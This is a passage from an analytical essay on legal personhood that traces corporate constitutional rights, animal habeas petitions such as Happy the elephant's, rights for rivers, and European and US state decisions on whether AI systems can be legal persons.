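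Winkler describes the figures as counts of cases "dealing with" each group's rights, though people often quote them as cases brought "by" each group. They show whose problems took up the Court's time, but not who won. In the same era, the Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) and struck down minimum-wage laws and a law on the weight of bread loaves.

### From property to political speech

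In the early twentieth century, the Court allowed corporations property rights but not rights tied to personal liberty, such as free speech. It also refused them the privilege against self-incrimination, reasoning that only an individual can exercise it.

Liberal judges did much to remove the limit on speech. The Court gave newspaper companies the right to publish because freedom of the press would mean little without it. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the civil rights organisation, was also a corporation that went to court to establish its rights. Winkler points out that the Court has rarely distinguished between kinds of corporation, so the victories of newspapers and campaign groups helped ordinary businesses too.

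*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) extended these rights to political spending. Massachusetts banned companies from spending money on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business. The bank and several other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax, so they challenged the ban in court. The Supreme Court struck it down 5–4. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, set aside whether corporations have the same rights as people. He reasoned that political speech is valuable because it informs the public, regardless of who is speaking.

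Justice William Rehnquist dissented, quoting Marshall's description of a corporation as an artificial being with only the properties its charter confers. On that view, a state that creates a company for business has not given it a right to campaign. Both sides could claim support from older cases.

The plaintiff in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) was a conservative nonprofit corporation that got most of its money from individual donors. According to the ABA Journal, it wanted to buy television advertisements in early 2008 for a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton, who was then running for president. Federal law barred corporations from spending their general funds on campaign advertisements shortly before an election. The Court struck down this restriction, again by five votes to four, for business corporations as well as nonprofits.

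Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the associational argument, calling corporations "associations of citizens". Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that corporations are not members of "We the People", for whom the Constitution was established. Gans and Kendall, two critics of the ruling, see this disagreement over what a corporation is as the central one. Justice Antonin Scalia argued separately that no historical evidence showed that the government could restrict the speech of business corporations. But *Originalist or Original*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, points out that the majority did not rely on the Constitution's original meaning.

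### How well the three accounts fit

Corporations have no moral status, so the moral account seems unable to explain why they gained rights. Its defenders could reply that the rights in these cases ultimately belonged to human beings: the college's donors, the bank's members, and the citizens who supported Citizens United. That reply works for a small group with a shared purpose, but less well for a railroad, whose shareholders may disagree about politics and mostly bought their shares to make money. It also cannot explain why the Court was so receptive to shareholders' indirect claims under the Fourteenth Amendment while it did so little for Black Americans, whose claims were direct and whom the amendment was written to protect.

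The doctrinal account explains corporate rights better than it explained the case of Louisiana's voters. The associational argument appeared in 1809, and courts were still using it to decide cases in 2010. Courts also refused some rights to very wealthy litigants. Companies cannot vote, and tobacco companies that sued for the protections of criminal defendants still have no privilege against self-incrimination.

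However, courts have been selective in applying the argument that a company inherits its members' rights. Shareholders can vote and can refuse to incriminate themselves, but a company can do neither. Judges need some further principle to decide which rights pass to the company, and they have largely decided one right at a time. The American Constitution Society's *Beyond Citizens United* (2010), a brief opposing corporate political rights, calls the result "piecemeal and unwarranted fabrication".

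The judges' politics also mattered, and the legal texts alone did not dictate their positions. Winkler writes that Marshall protected corporations partly to strengthen the new federal government, and that Justice Stephen Field, who wrote the 1888 opinion, saw corporate rights as a defence against socialism. Roger Taney, the chief justice who ruled against Dred Scott, wanted to keep corporate rights narrow.

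Money clearly helped corporations, mainly by letting them hire the best lawyers of their day and keep suing, and less by putting pressure on elected politicians. When *San Mateo* produced no ruling, Southern Pacific had another case on the way. A railroad that pays property tax every year can justify the cost of years of lawsuits, because one win lowers every later bill. David Ryanes, who sued over the loss of his vote in Louisiana, could expect no comparable financial return, and his case ended in the state courts.

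A successful constitutional lawsuit overrules lawmakers instead of pressing them to agree, so the leverage account has to be broadened to include this kind of power. But lawsuits can also put pressure on lawmakers. Winkler notes that the expense of defending a law in court can discourage legislators from passing the next one, even if the company loses. Money and doctrine both mattered in this history, because money largely determined which questions reached the Court and how often, while doctrine limited which rulings companies could win.

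### Why the associational argument fits AI systems badly

Under the associational argument, an organisation's rights derive from the rights of the people in it. A company that owns an AI system can base a claim on the rights of its shareholders and staff, but any resulting right belongs to the company. Quartz describes a lawsuit in which the AI developer Anthropic argues that the Pentagon cannot force it to build tools it finds unconscionable, because that would be compelled speech. If Anthropic won, the right would belong to Anthropic, and its AI model, Claude, would gain no rights.

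Even the company's claim that its system's output is its own speech is open to doubt. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, because nobody expresses themselves when a model generates text. A developer could answer that it chose how to train the model and what the model will refuse to write. But the developer does not know in advance what the model will write to each user, so its connection to the output is weaker than a newspaper's connection to its editorials.

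The difficulty is greatest for a system with no owner, like the imaginary AI Inc., the company that a property tycoon left under an agent's permanent control. Delaware's draft law for companies that AI agents could manage makes such cases easier to imagine. *Dartmouth College* is the nearest precedent, because there too the people who had put up the money no longer had any interest in it. A lawyer for AI Inc. could argue that the company stands in the tycoon's place. That argument would protect the tycoon's plan to promote business in one district, but it would not help the agent pursue other goals, because an AI system acting for its own ends can't rely on anyone else's rights.

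Powell reasoned in *Bellotti* that political speech deserves protection because of its value to the public, and that this value does not depend on the speaker. On that reasoning, it may not matter whether a human being is behind the speech. A court could protect an AI system's political messages for the sake of the people who read them, without deciding whether the system is a person.

Courts may not go that far. Powell was writing about companies run by people, and a judge could hold that the First Amendment protects only speech that a person chose to make. The right would also be narrow, since it would in substance belong to readers and would not let the system own property or sue. But it would protect an activity that can change votes, so an AI system might get legal protection for political persuasion well before it got any right based on its own interests.

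### Whether the right to spend wins further rights

Many critics of corporate rights worry about a feedback loop. A company with a right to spend money on politics can help elect sympathetic politicians, who write favourable laws and choose favourable judges. Those judges then recognise more rights, which the company can use to gain more influence.

Precedent explains part of this loop. The majority in *Citizens United* relied on *Bellotti*. A lower court then applied *Citizens United* to strike down limits on donations to independent political groups. That ruling led to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Backers of the AI industry used super PACs in the 2026 midterms. In 2014 the Supreme Court also ruled that a federal statute entitled Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with 23,000 employees, to a religious exemption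 from a rule requiring employee health plans to cover birth control.

Polls found that large majorities of both parties opposed *Citizens United*. By 2016, sixteen states and hundreds of municipalities had endorsed a constitutional amendment to overturn the decision, but no such amendment has been adopted.

The evidence that spending wins new rights is weaker. Reclaim Democracy, a group that campaigns against corporate power, emphasises that Powell wrote a memo before joining the Court urging business to organise politically. The group credits the memo with influencing the creation of the Heritage Foundation and other conservative institutions. But the memo came before *Bellotti*, so it can't show that the right to spend created business influence. At most, it shows that organised business influence helped create that right.

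The order of the cases also counts against a strong loop. Corporations won access to federal courts, protection for their charters and equal protection long before they had any constitutional right to spend money on politics, so they did not need that right to win the others. They still had political influence in those years, since Congress did not ban corporate donations to federal candidates until 1907. *Citizens United* left that ban in place.

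Supreme Court justices serve for life, so campaign money can influence them only slowly, through the presidents who nominate them and the senators who confirm them. Winkler finds that the Court has favoured business for most of its history, whether liberals or conservatives were in the majority. This tendency began when John Marshall was chief justice, so election spending is unlikely to be its main cause. However, Winkler's evidence is a history of cases, which cannot be used to measure how much a given amount of spending changes the law.

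Even a weak loop could have lasting effects, because constitutional rights are hard to take back. A legislature can repeal a statute that turns out badly, including one that creates a new kind of company. But once the Supreme Court has ruled that the Constitution protects such companies' speech, opponents have to amend the Constitution or wait for the Court to overturn its ruling.

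## Rights for animals and rivers

Corporations could pay for the lawsuits that won them rights. Elephants and rivers have no money or votes, so they can gain rights only through the strength of the argument or through people who take their side. Elephants have the better moral claim, since there is good evidence that they can suffer and none that rivers can, but rivers have had more success in gaining legal rights.

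### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant, arrived at the Bronx Zoo in New York in 1977. Two other elephants later injured her companion, Grumpy, so badly that the zoo put Grumpy down. A second companion fell ill and died in 2006, and the zoo kept Happy apart from other elephants after that. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked a court to grant Happy a writ of habeas corpus, an old common-law order that makes a jailer justify holding someone. The group wanted her moved to an elephant sanctuary. It argued that an animal as intelligent and autonomous as Happy has a right to liberty, and did not claim that the zoo had broken any animal-welfare law.

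The evidence about elephants' minds was strong. Joyce Poole, who had studied them in the field for over forty years, described elephants that help injured companions stand and that guard their dead. Happy was the first elephant to pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. The zoo mostly disputed whether a move would help, and its chief veterinarian warned that leaving a familiar home could damage her health. The group's case was weaker on that point because its experts had written about elephants in general, not about Happy's condition.

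New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against Happy five to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that this made no legal difference. The majority said that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, and that no court had ever applied it to an animal. The group had also asked for Happy to be moved from one enclosure to another, but New York law generally reserves the writ for prisoners entitled to immediate release.

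The majority also connected rights with duties, as another New York court had in the chimpanzee case of 2014. DiFiore wrote that humans can bear duties as a species, which would cover infants, while animals cannot bear them "individually" or "collectively". Corporations do bear duties, and DiFiore described them as constructs through which humans act, citing *Pembina*, the 1888 case on corporate personhood. An AI system that could pay damages might meet the duties requirement but would still fail because it is not human.

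DiFiore then argued that if Happy won, farmers, pet owners, police forces and researchers might all have to defend lawsuits, with "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society". This argument is about consequences and does not depend on precedent or on anything about Happy. None of those people were parties to the case, but the possible harm to them counted against Happy.

Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent argued that the majority had misread the history of habeas corpus. English and American judges had granted the writ to people whom the law treated as property or as having no separate legal existence. In 1772 Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 the New York Court of Appeals itself upheld the release of eight enslaved people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought into the state. Judges also used the writ to free wives from husbands who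 had a legal right to confine them, and to move children from one guardian to another, which is close to what Happy's lawyers wanted. Somerset's case did not set off a large number of successful claims. In the year after it, only two enslaved people in England gained their freedom in habeas proceedings, both through settlements.

The majority called the comparison with enslaved people "odious". Wilson had made it carefully. He opened with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906, and warned against equating the suffering of animals with that of enslaved people. The history shows that judges could grant the writ to someone with almost no legal rights, but Somerset was human, so his release is weaker evidence that the writ can cover another species.

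Wilson would have given Happy only a hearing, at which a judge would weigh her interest in leaving against the zoo's interest in keeping her. Wilson thought the zoo's interest was small because it had already decided to acquire no more elephants. Judge Jenny Rivera would have granted the writ outright. She called the majority's reasoning circular because it gave humans a right to liberty for being human and never explained why species should matter.

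### Later rulings on animals

American courts have kept rejecting petitions on behalf of animals. In January 2025 Colorado's supreme court ruled 6–0 against five elephants, and ABA Journal's *Animal Law* quotes the court as saying the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person". The Pennsylvania Superior Court rejected a petition for five more elephants in October 2026. Judge Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, wrote that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ" (habeas corpus), although according to Wilson, people the law classed as chattels had obtained it. The court adopted the trial judge's opinion, which relied on dictionaries and a state statute that defines "person" to include corporations, trusts and natural persons.

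In Michigan the group filed a 109-page complaint on behalf of seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. The state's Court of Appeals ruled against the group in October 2025 in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (opinion by Judge Ackerman, 2025). According to CBS News' *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules*, the judges thought an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point", and that any change was for the state's supreme court to make. That court declined to hear the case in July 2026. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, citing evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn" (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). The group asked the court to reconsider in August.

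On 9 November 2026, Hawaii's supreme court heard a similar case about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who share a 1.5-acre enclosure at Honolulu Zoo. Their lawyers asked only for a hearing on whether the elephants could go free, according to *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026).

The American results fit the doctrinal account fairly well, since a good lawyer could have predicted nearly all of them. They also fit the leverage account, because the claimants had little power and many people have an economic interest in owning animals. They count against the moral account, because courts accepted the evidence about elephants' minds and then treated it as irrelevant.

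A few foreign courts have instead ruled in favor of animals. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. In a 2020 ruling on a solitary elephant, which Rivera quotes, the Islamabad High Court held that animals have "natural rights". These cases support the moral account better, because the judges responded to the animals' own capacities and needs. But people had campaigned for these animals, and moving them did not threaten farming or medical research.

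### Whether judges should leave it to legislatures

DiFiore ended by directing the debate about animals to the legislature. Colorado's judges said much the same. Nonprofit Issues' *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights* quotes them as calling animal personhood a "monumental change" that lawmakers would be expected to make explicit. There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to a legislature, which can hear from everyone affected, choose which species to cover, and fund guardians and inspectors, while a judge hears two sets of lawyers argue about one animal.

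The argument is weaker in New York, because the majority conceded that courts, not the legislature, define the scope of the common-law writ. Judges made the rule, so they could change it. Wilson pointed out that the same court had changed the common law a year earlier, when it let a grandmother claim damages for her distress over a grandchild's death. Liebman adds that legislators may not deliberate any better, since the debates over the Idaho and Utah nonpersonhood statutes, which cover animals and nature as well as AI, were full of false examples.

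Courts' deference to legislatures also affects who can win, because a court has to answer a petitioner, however unpopular, while a legislature can ignore a claim that nobody powerful supports. Animals have done best in legislatures when people organised for them. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, founded in New York in 1866, lobbied successfully the next year for a broad anti-cruelty law that let the society itself investigate and prosecute offenders. Such laws restrict animals' owners much less than personhood would.

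### Three bodies of water

Legislatures have been more willing to recognise rights for rivers and other ecosystems. Liebman cites a count of six countries with some form of rights for nature, though courts have hardly tested most of these laws.

| Claimant | Who asked | Who decided | What rights followed | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy (New York, 2022) | Nonhuman Rights Project | The state's highest court | None | No official guardian |
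| Whanganui River (New Zealand, 2017) | Whanganui Māori | Parliament, after a negotiated settlement | The rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person | Two guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by Māori with interests in the river |
| Mar Menor lagoon (Spain, 2022) | About 640,000 petitioners | Parliament | To exist and evolve naturally; to protection, conservation and restoration | Committees of officials, residents and scientists; anyone may also sue |
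| Ganges and Yamuna (India, 2017) | A citizen suing over encroachment on public land | A state high court; the Supreme Court then suspended the ruling | Those of a living person, until the suspension | Three government officials |

Whanganui Māori began petitioning Parliament in the 1870s over the Crown's treatment of their river. They argued that the Crown had taken control of it without their consent, in breach of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. They sued for the riverbed in 1938 and finally lost in 1962. In 2014 they signed a settlement with the government that included NZ$80 million in redress and a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health. Parliament made the settlement law in 2017.

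The law treats the river as a single living whole from the mountains to the sea, and it transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river. Personhood was a useful compromise because the Crown and Māori no longer had to agree on which of them owned the river. The law took little from anyone else, since it left private land and existing rights to use the water unchanged.

The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon on Spain's south-east coast. Fertiliser from nearby farms fed algae that used up the oxygen in the water, and large numbers of dead fish washed ashore in 2019 and 2021. Teresa Vicente, a legal philosopher at the University of Murcia, led a campaign to put a citizens' bill before parliament, which in Spain requires 500,000 signatures. Parliament passed the bill in 2022, and Spain's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the law from the far-right party Vox in 2024.

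In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in the Indian Himalayas, declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna to be legal persons. The ruling had support in precedent. Indian law has long treated Hindu deities as legal persons that can own property through human managers, and many Hindus worship the Ganges as a goddess. The state government appealed, objecting that the rivers run through several states and that it was unclear who would pay damages when a river flooded. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

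The Ganges case is a useful test because legal principle and political power favoured different outcomes. The judges had a good analogy and were willing to use it, but the government that would have to carry out the ruling opposed it. The government got the ruling suspended, which supports the view that political power decides. The evidence is limited, though, because the government's objections were partly legal and the suspension did not settle whether the analogy was sound.

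### Why a river won and an elephant lost

These cases count heavily against the moral account if it is about the claimant's own moral status. Happy, an elephant with an admittedly complex mind, won no rights, while a river that feels nothing became a legal person. The river had organised people behind it who could negotiate with a government. Happy had a campaign group, but no community whose own rights depended on hers.

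The river laws may instead rest on the moral claims of the people involved. Whanganui Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and they had a serious grievance about a broken treaty. On this reading, New Zealand's Parliament responded to a moral argument about what the Crown owed to Māori.

That seems largely right, but the grievance was already strong in the 1870s, and Parliament did little about it for more than a century. Political pressure helps explain the timing. After years of Māori protest, Parliament created a tribunal for treaty claims in 1975, and in 1985 allowed it to examine grievances going back to 1840. The tribunal upheld the Whanganui claim in 1999. The government that signed the settlement also relied on the Māori Party for support in Parliament. The treaty gave Māori a legal argument that most campaigners lack, but they needed political help to get a remedy.

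The treaty explanation does not fit Spain, where nobody had a comparable historical claim. Many people around the Mar Menor wanted clean water because they fished or swam there or depended on tourists. Christopher Stone, whose 1972 article *Should Trees Have Standing?* introduced the idea of rights for nature to American law, thought the strongest case for such rights was their advantage to humans. Campaigners for elephants cannot offer most people a similar benefit.

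Local support is not always enough to secure legal rights for a river or lake. After a farm business sued, a federal court struck down an ordinance in Toledo, Ohio, that gave rights to Lake Erie. When residents of Orange County, Florida, sought rights for two rivers, the state passed a law in 2020 forbidding local governments to grant such rights. In both places, opponents who lost or expected to lose locally could turn to a higher authority.

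### Guardians

A being that cannot go to court needs someone else to exercise its rights. Parents and guardians do this for children, and outsiders have long brought habeas petitions for captives. Louis Napoleon, a free Black New Yorker, brought the petition that freed the eight people in the Lemmon case.

Deciding who should speak for an animal or a river is harder. The Nonhuman Rights Project appointed itself the representative of Happy the elephant and wanted to choose her sanctuary. The zoo also claimed to know what was good for her, and nobody could ask Happy. New Zealand's law handles this better, because the Crown and Māori each nominate a guardian and the two must act on the river's behalf. The Ganges ruling made officials the river's guardians, including two from the state government that then appealed against the ruling.

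Guardianship also gives power to the guardian. The Whanganui law gives Māori an official voice in decisions about their river, which was much of what they wanted. Unlike a river, an AI system could say what it wants, but its developer could have trained it to want whatever suits the developer. If the developer were also the system's guardian, it could use the system's rights for its own purposes, and a court would find it hard to tell whose interests a claim made on the system's behalf served.

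## Refusals of AI personhood in Europe, the courts and US states

Campaigners for elephants and rivers wanted rights that would protect them, whereas the first major official proposal to make AI systems legal persons was meant to ensure that somebody paid when a robot caused damage. The proposal came from European legislators and did not depend on robots having interests. The European Union dropped the idea, courts in several countries refused to treat an AI system as an inventor or author, and four US states have passed laws against AI personhood.

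### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so it asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, perhaps with a registration number linking each robot to its own fund. The most ambitious option was to create a new legal status "in the long run" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, making them "electronic persons" responsible for "making good any damage they may cause".

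The resolution's supporters worried that if a robot kept learning after its sale, a victim might struggle to trace the damage to a mistake by the manufacturer or owner. An electronic person, a kind of juristic person with its own fund, would have given the victim somebody to sue.

In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote an open letter to the Commission against the idea. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. They also thought no existing kind of person was a suitable model, because robots treated like natural persons would acquire human rights, and robots treated like companies would need human beings to direct them. Shawn Bayern's reading of American company law weakens the point about companies, because it would allow a company with no human members.

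The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that existing persons could be held responsible for harm caused by autonomous systems, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that develop and use AI. Another 2024 law makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, in products they put on the market after 9 December 2026. The main argument for electronic personhood, that it would help compensate victims, no longer applied once legislators had simpler ways to do so.

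Saudi Arabia appeared to go much further in October 2017, when it announced at a technology conference that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen. Liebman notes that the government never released any documents to support the claim, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

### Stephen Thaler's inventor and artist

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS. He applied for patents in several countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming DABUS as the sole inventor. He claimed the patents for himself, as the machine's owner, so even a complete victory would not have made DABUS a person with property.

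A US appeals court ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). American patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that the word means a human being. It said it didn't need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the rights of AI systems. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023, also based on the wording of a statute. An Australian judge accepted Thaler's argument in 2021, reasoning that an inventor can be any thing that invents, but an appeal court reversed the ruling the next year. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office doesn't examine the merits of applications.

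Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming another of his AI systems as the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that an author must be human. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", but it treats authors as able to own property, sign documents and leave heirs, and it bases the length of many copyrights on the author's lifespan. Thaler replied that companies count as authors of what their employees create. The court agreed that they do, but held that a human must first make the work. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the patent case in 2023 and the copyright case in March 2026, which left the lower courts' rulings in place without deciding whether they were right.

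The doctrinal account explains these cases well. Judges in different countries interpreted similar wording and mostly reached the same answer, and there is no sign that political influence mattered. But the courts decided little, since they never considered whether either system had moral status, and a legislature could reverse the results by changing a few words.

### What the state laws forbid

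American state legislatures have addressed personhood directly. Their laws and bills look alike in a headline, but they differ in scope.

| State | Status | What it covers | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects | Says they "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | In force since April 2023 | AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | Excludes them from the word "person" in state statutes |
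| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Eleven categories, including AI, plants, land and weather | Forbids courts, agencies, local councils and the legislature to grant or recognise legal personhood |
| Tennessee | In force since April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines | Excludes them from the word "person" in state statutes |
| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate | AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | Forbids granting them personhood |
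| Ohio (HB 469) | Still in a House committee in late November 2026 | AI | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from personhood, marriage, property and company office |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | AI | Confirms that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability |

Idaho's law came first. Representative Tammy Nichols's original bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Read literally, those terms would have included human beings and perhaps companies. The replacement, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 720* (2022), added the word "nonhuman" and protected companies and other entities that state law had recognised before July 2022. The law does not define personhood, so it is unclear whether giving an AI system one power, such as the right to hold a bank account, would violate it.

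The North Dakota Legislative Assembly began with a much broader bill, which declared an individual's rights superior to those of AI systems, animals, corporations and government bodies, and denied all of these "any right personhood entails". A separate clause exempted existing organisations. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text with a definition. As passed, *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines "person" as an individual, an organisation or a government body, and excludes AI. It repeats Idaho's first mistake by excluding "an animal" without the word "nonhuman", although "individual" presumably still covers people.

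A definition is weaker than a ban because it only governs how judges read the word "person" in state statutes. A future legislature could leave the definition in place and still pass a law that lets AI systems own property. Liebman therefore does not count North Dakota's law as a nonpersonhood statute.

Utah's law is the broadest of the four. The Utah Code defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person, so the law rules out both human rights and juristic personhood for AI systems. A Utah court could not treat an AI system as a person even just to make it pay damages.

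Sources disagree about which terms Tennessee's law covers. The summary of the enacted law on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, mentions only the word "person". The law firm Orrick also lists "human being", "life" and "natural person". FastDemocracy is probably right, because much of Orrick's list matches the sponsors' description of the bill before it passed.

Ohio's bill is the most detailed about what an AI system could not do. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), an AI system could not be a spouse, serve as a company director or manager, or own property. The bill would attribute its assets to whoever developed, deployed or operated it.

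These details affect AI Inc., Kurki's imaginary company under an AI agent's permanent control. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee still treat companies as persons, and none of their statutes expressly forbids an AI system to run one. A lawyer could argue that the company is the person and the AI system only its manager. Ohio's bill would block that arrangement by keeping AI systems out of company management. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI systems run. Delaware's draft law would openly allow such companies.

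### The case for refusing

The sponsors' most practical argument is about liability. Representative Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, told SAN in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to make sure "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Two law professors in the same article, Michael Froomkin and Sital Kalantry, shared his concern. Chesterman's driverless car example also illustrates it. Kentucky's proposal addresses the same problem in criminal law. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that its sponsor, Adrielle Camuel, is a Democrat.

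European legislators proposed electronic persons so that victims would be compensated, and American legislators oppose AI personhood for the same reason. They disagree mostly about whether an AI would have the money to pay. Victims could recover damages from a robot with its own insured fund, but if the robot owned nothing, personhood would only help its manufacturer avoid liability. Nobody can be sure that a developer would put enough money into the fund, because the scale of the harm that AI systems might do is unknown.

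Even under a ban on AI personhood, a developer can limit its liability by putting a risky system in a subsidiary with little money, because the subsidiary is already a legal person with limited liability. Ohio's bill would let victims pursue a parent company that deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Under the bill, calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce the developer's liability. California's narrower law stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. It addresses much of the sponsors' concern without deciding what an AI system is.

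The sponsors also want humans to stay in control. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Representative Michele Reneau pointed to chatbots on election ballots and companies "exploring AI 'CEOs'". Nichols has argued that AI personhood would give machines the same standing in courts and contracts as humans or companies. A system that could own property and sue would be harder for its developer to switch off and for a government to restrain.

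This argument is stronger because AI systems can be copied. In testimony recorded in the North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), electrical engineer Richard Jensen pointed out that anyone can duplicate an AI program as easily as a computer file. If every copy had rights, whoever could afford the most computers could create the most persons. Liebman, who opposes the nonpersonhood statutes, also warns that billions of new rights-holders controlled by companies or governments could skew elections if they had the vote. This is a good reason not to give AI systems votes, but a weaker reason to deny them a narrow legal status that lets them pay damages.

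The third argument for these laws is that elected legislators should decide questions of personhood. American judges have said so repeatedly, including in the ruling against Happy the elephant. If legislators are the right people to extend personhood, they are also entitled to refuse it. Without these laws, an AI developer or a campaign group could look for one sympathetic judge and win a change that most voters oppose. But this argument depends partly on how well the legislators considered the question.

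### The hearings in Idaho and Utah

Liebman reviewed recordings of the hearings and debates in Idaho and Utah and found that legislators spent little time on AI. Nichols told an Idaho committee that the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared animal personhood would interfere with its business. She conceded that nobody was campaigning for nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative campaign group, presented the bill as a defence of property rights, including the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology.

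When Nichols was asked for examples of harm, she described an orangutan that had brought its personhood from Argentina to Florida and a Texas brothel that had planned to give its robots workers' rights. She had also told the committee about a tree in Georgia that owned a house. Liebman found that all three examples misrepresented the law. An Argentine appeal court had already overturned the ruling that made the orangutan a person. The tree's ownership of property is a local legend in Athens, where residents treat it as the owner of the ground within eight feet of its trunk, but no court has ruled on its status.

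In Utah, Representative Walt Brooks said that the idea came from a constituent and that he had laughed when he first heard it. After looking up personhood online, he concluded that environmentalists were using it as a weapon. Much of the opposition concerned the shrinking Great Salt Lake. One witness cited a survey in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting it. That finding weakens the claim that the law reflected public opinion on nature, but the survey did not ask about AI. A state senator asked how anyone could give a cow a driving licence or the vote, although infants and companies are legal persons and have neither. The full Senate then passed the bill without debate.

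By Liebman's count, Republicans in the two states voted 162–5 for the laws and Democrats 34–3 against. The official totals for the four chambers include eight fewer votes in favour than this count, but the party split is clear either way. Liebman attributes the split to a conservative philosophy that resists giving legal status to new groups, and shows that both sponsors were firmly conservative. Religion also played a part, since several supporters of these laws in different states argued that rights come from God and belong to human beings.

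The split may reflect disagreement about rivers and animals more than about AI. Tennessee's law, which covers only machines, passed the state's House 93–2. But the wider list cannot be the whole explanation, because North Dakota's law, which also covers animals and nature, passed 85–5 and 47–0, and the similar Oklahoma bill passed the House almost unanimously. Kentucky's bill had a Democratic sponsor, which also suggests that opposition to AI personhood is not confined to conservatives.

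The hearings give some support to the leverage account. An industry with influence in Idaho wanted the ban, and AI was added to a list whose main targets were animals and nature. The moral account fits the hearings poorly, because legislators did not examine any evidence about AI systems' minds. But these votes are a weak test of how legislators behave under pressure. No large company or voting bloc was demanding AI personhood, so legislators risked almost nothing by refusing it.

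### Embryos, companies and AI

Idaho and Utah both deny personhood to AI systems while treating human embryos as people for some purposes. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) asked how legislators justify the difference. Some opponents of abortion argue that an embryo is a person because it has the potential to become one. By that reasoning, an AI system that could develop human characteristics might also qualify.

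Kalantry looked at the legislative records, emailed Nichols and interviewed Brooks. Nichols replied that natural rights are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". Brooks thought AI might eventually look human in some ways but would still not be a person, and said that "pre-birth entities are persons". Kalantry concluded that both states use genetics as the test, under which an embryo belongs to the human species and an AI system does not, regardless of what either can do.

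Companies aren't human either, yet both states still treat them as persons. Kalantry regards this as a serious inconsistency that undermines the rule of law. The legislators could reasonably reply that natural persons are defined by genetics, while other things become juristic persons when that is useful. But they would then have to abandon Brooks's claim that a person is a human being "and that's it". They would also need a practical justification for banning juristic personhood for AI systems, because the systems' lack of human genes would not be enough.

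Kalantry thinks there is one. She uses a theory by the legal scholar Jessica Berg, under which a nonhuman entity can become a person if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if its personhood would benefit people. Companies qualify on the second ground because they let people pool money and give victims somebody to sue. Kalantry thinks AI systems currently qualify on neither, because they have no such interests and their personhood would protect developers from liability. She therefore agrees with the two states about the result, but her approach, unlike a genetic test, could give a different answer if AI systems changed.

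### Laws with no review date

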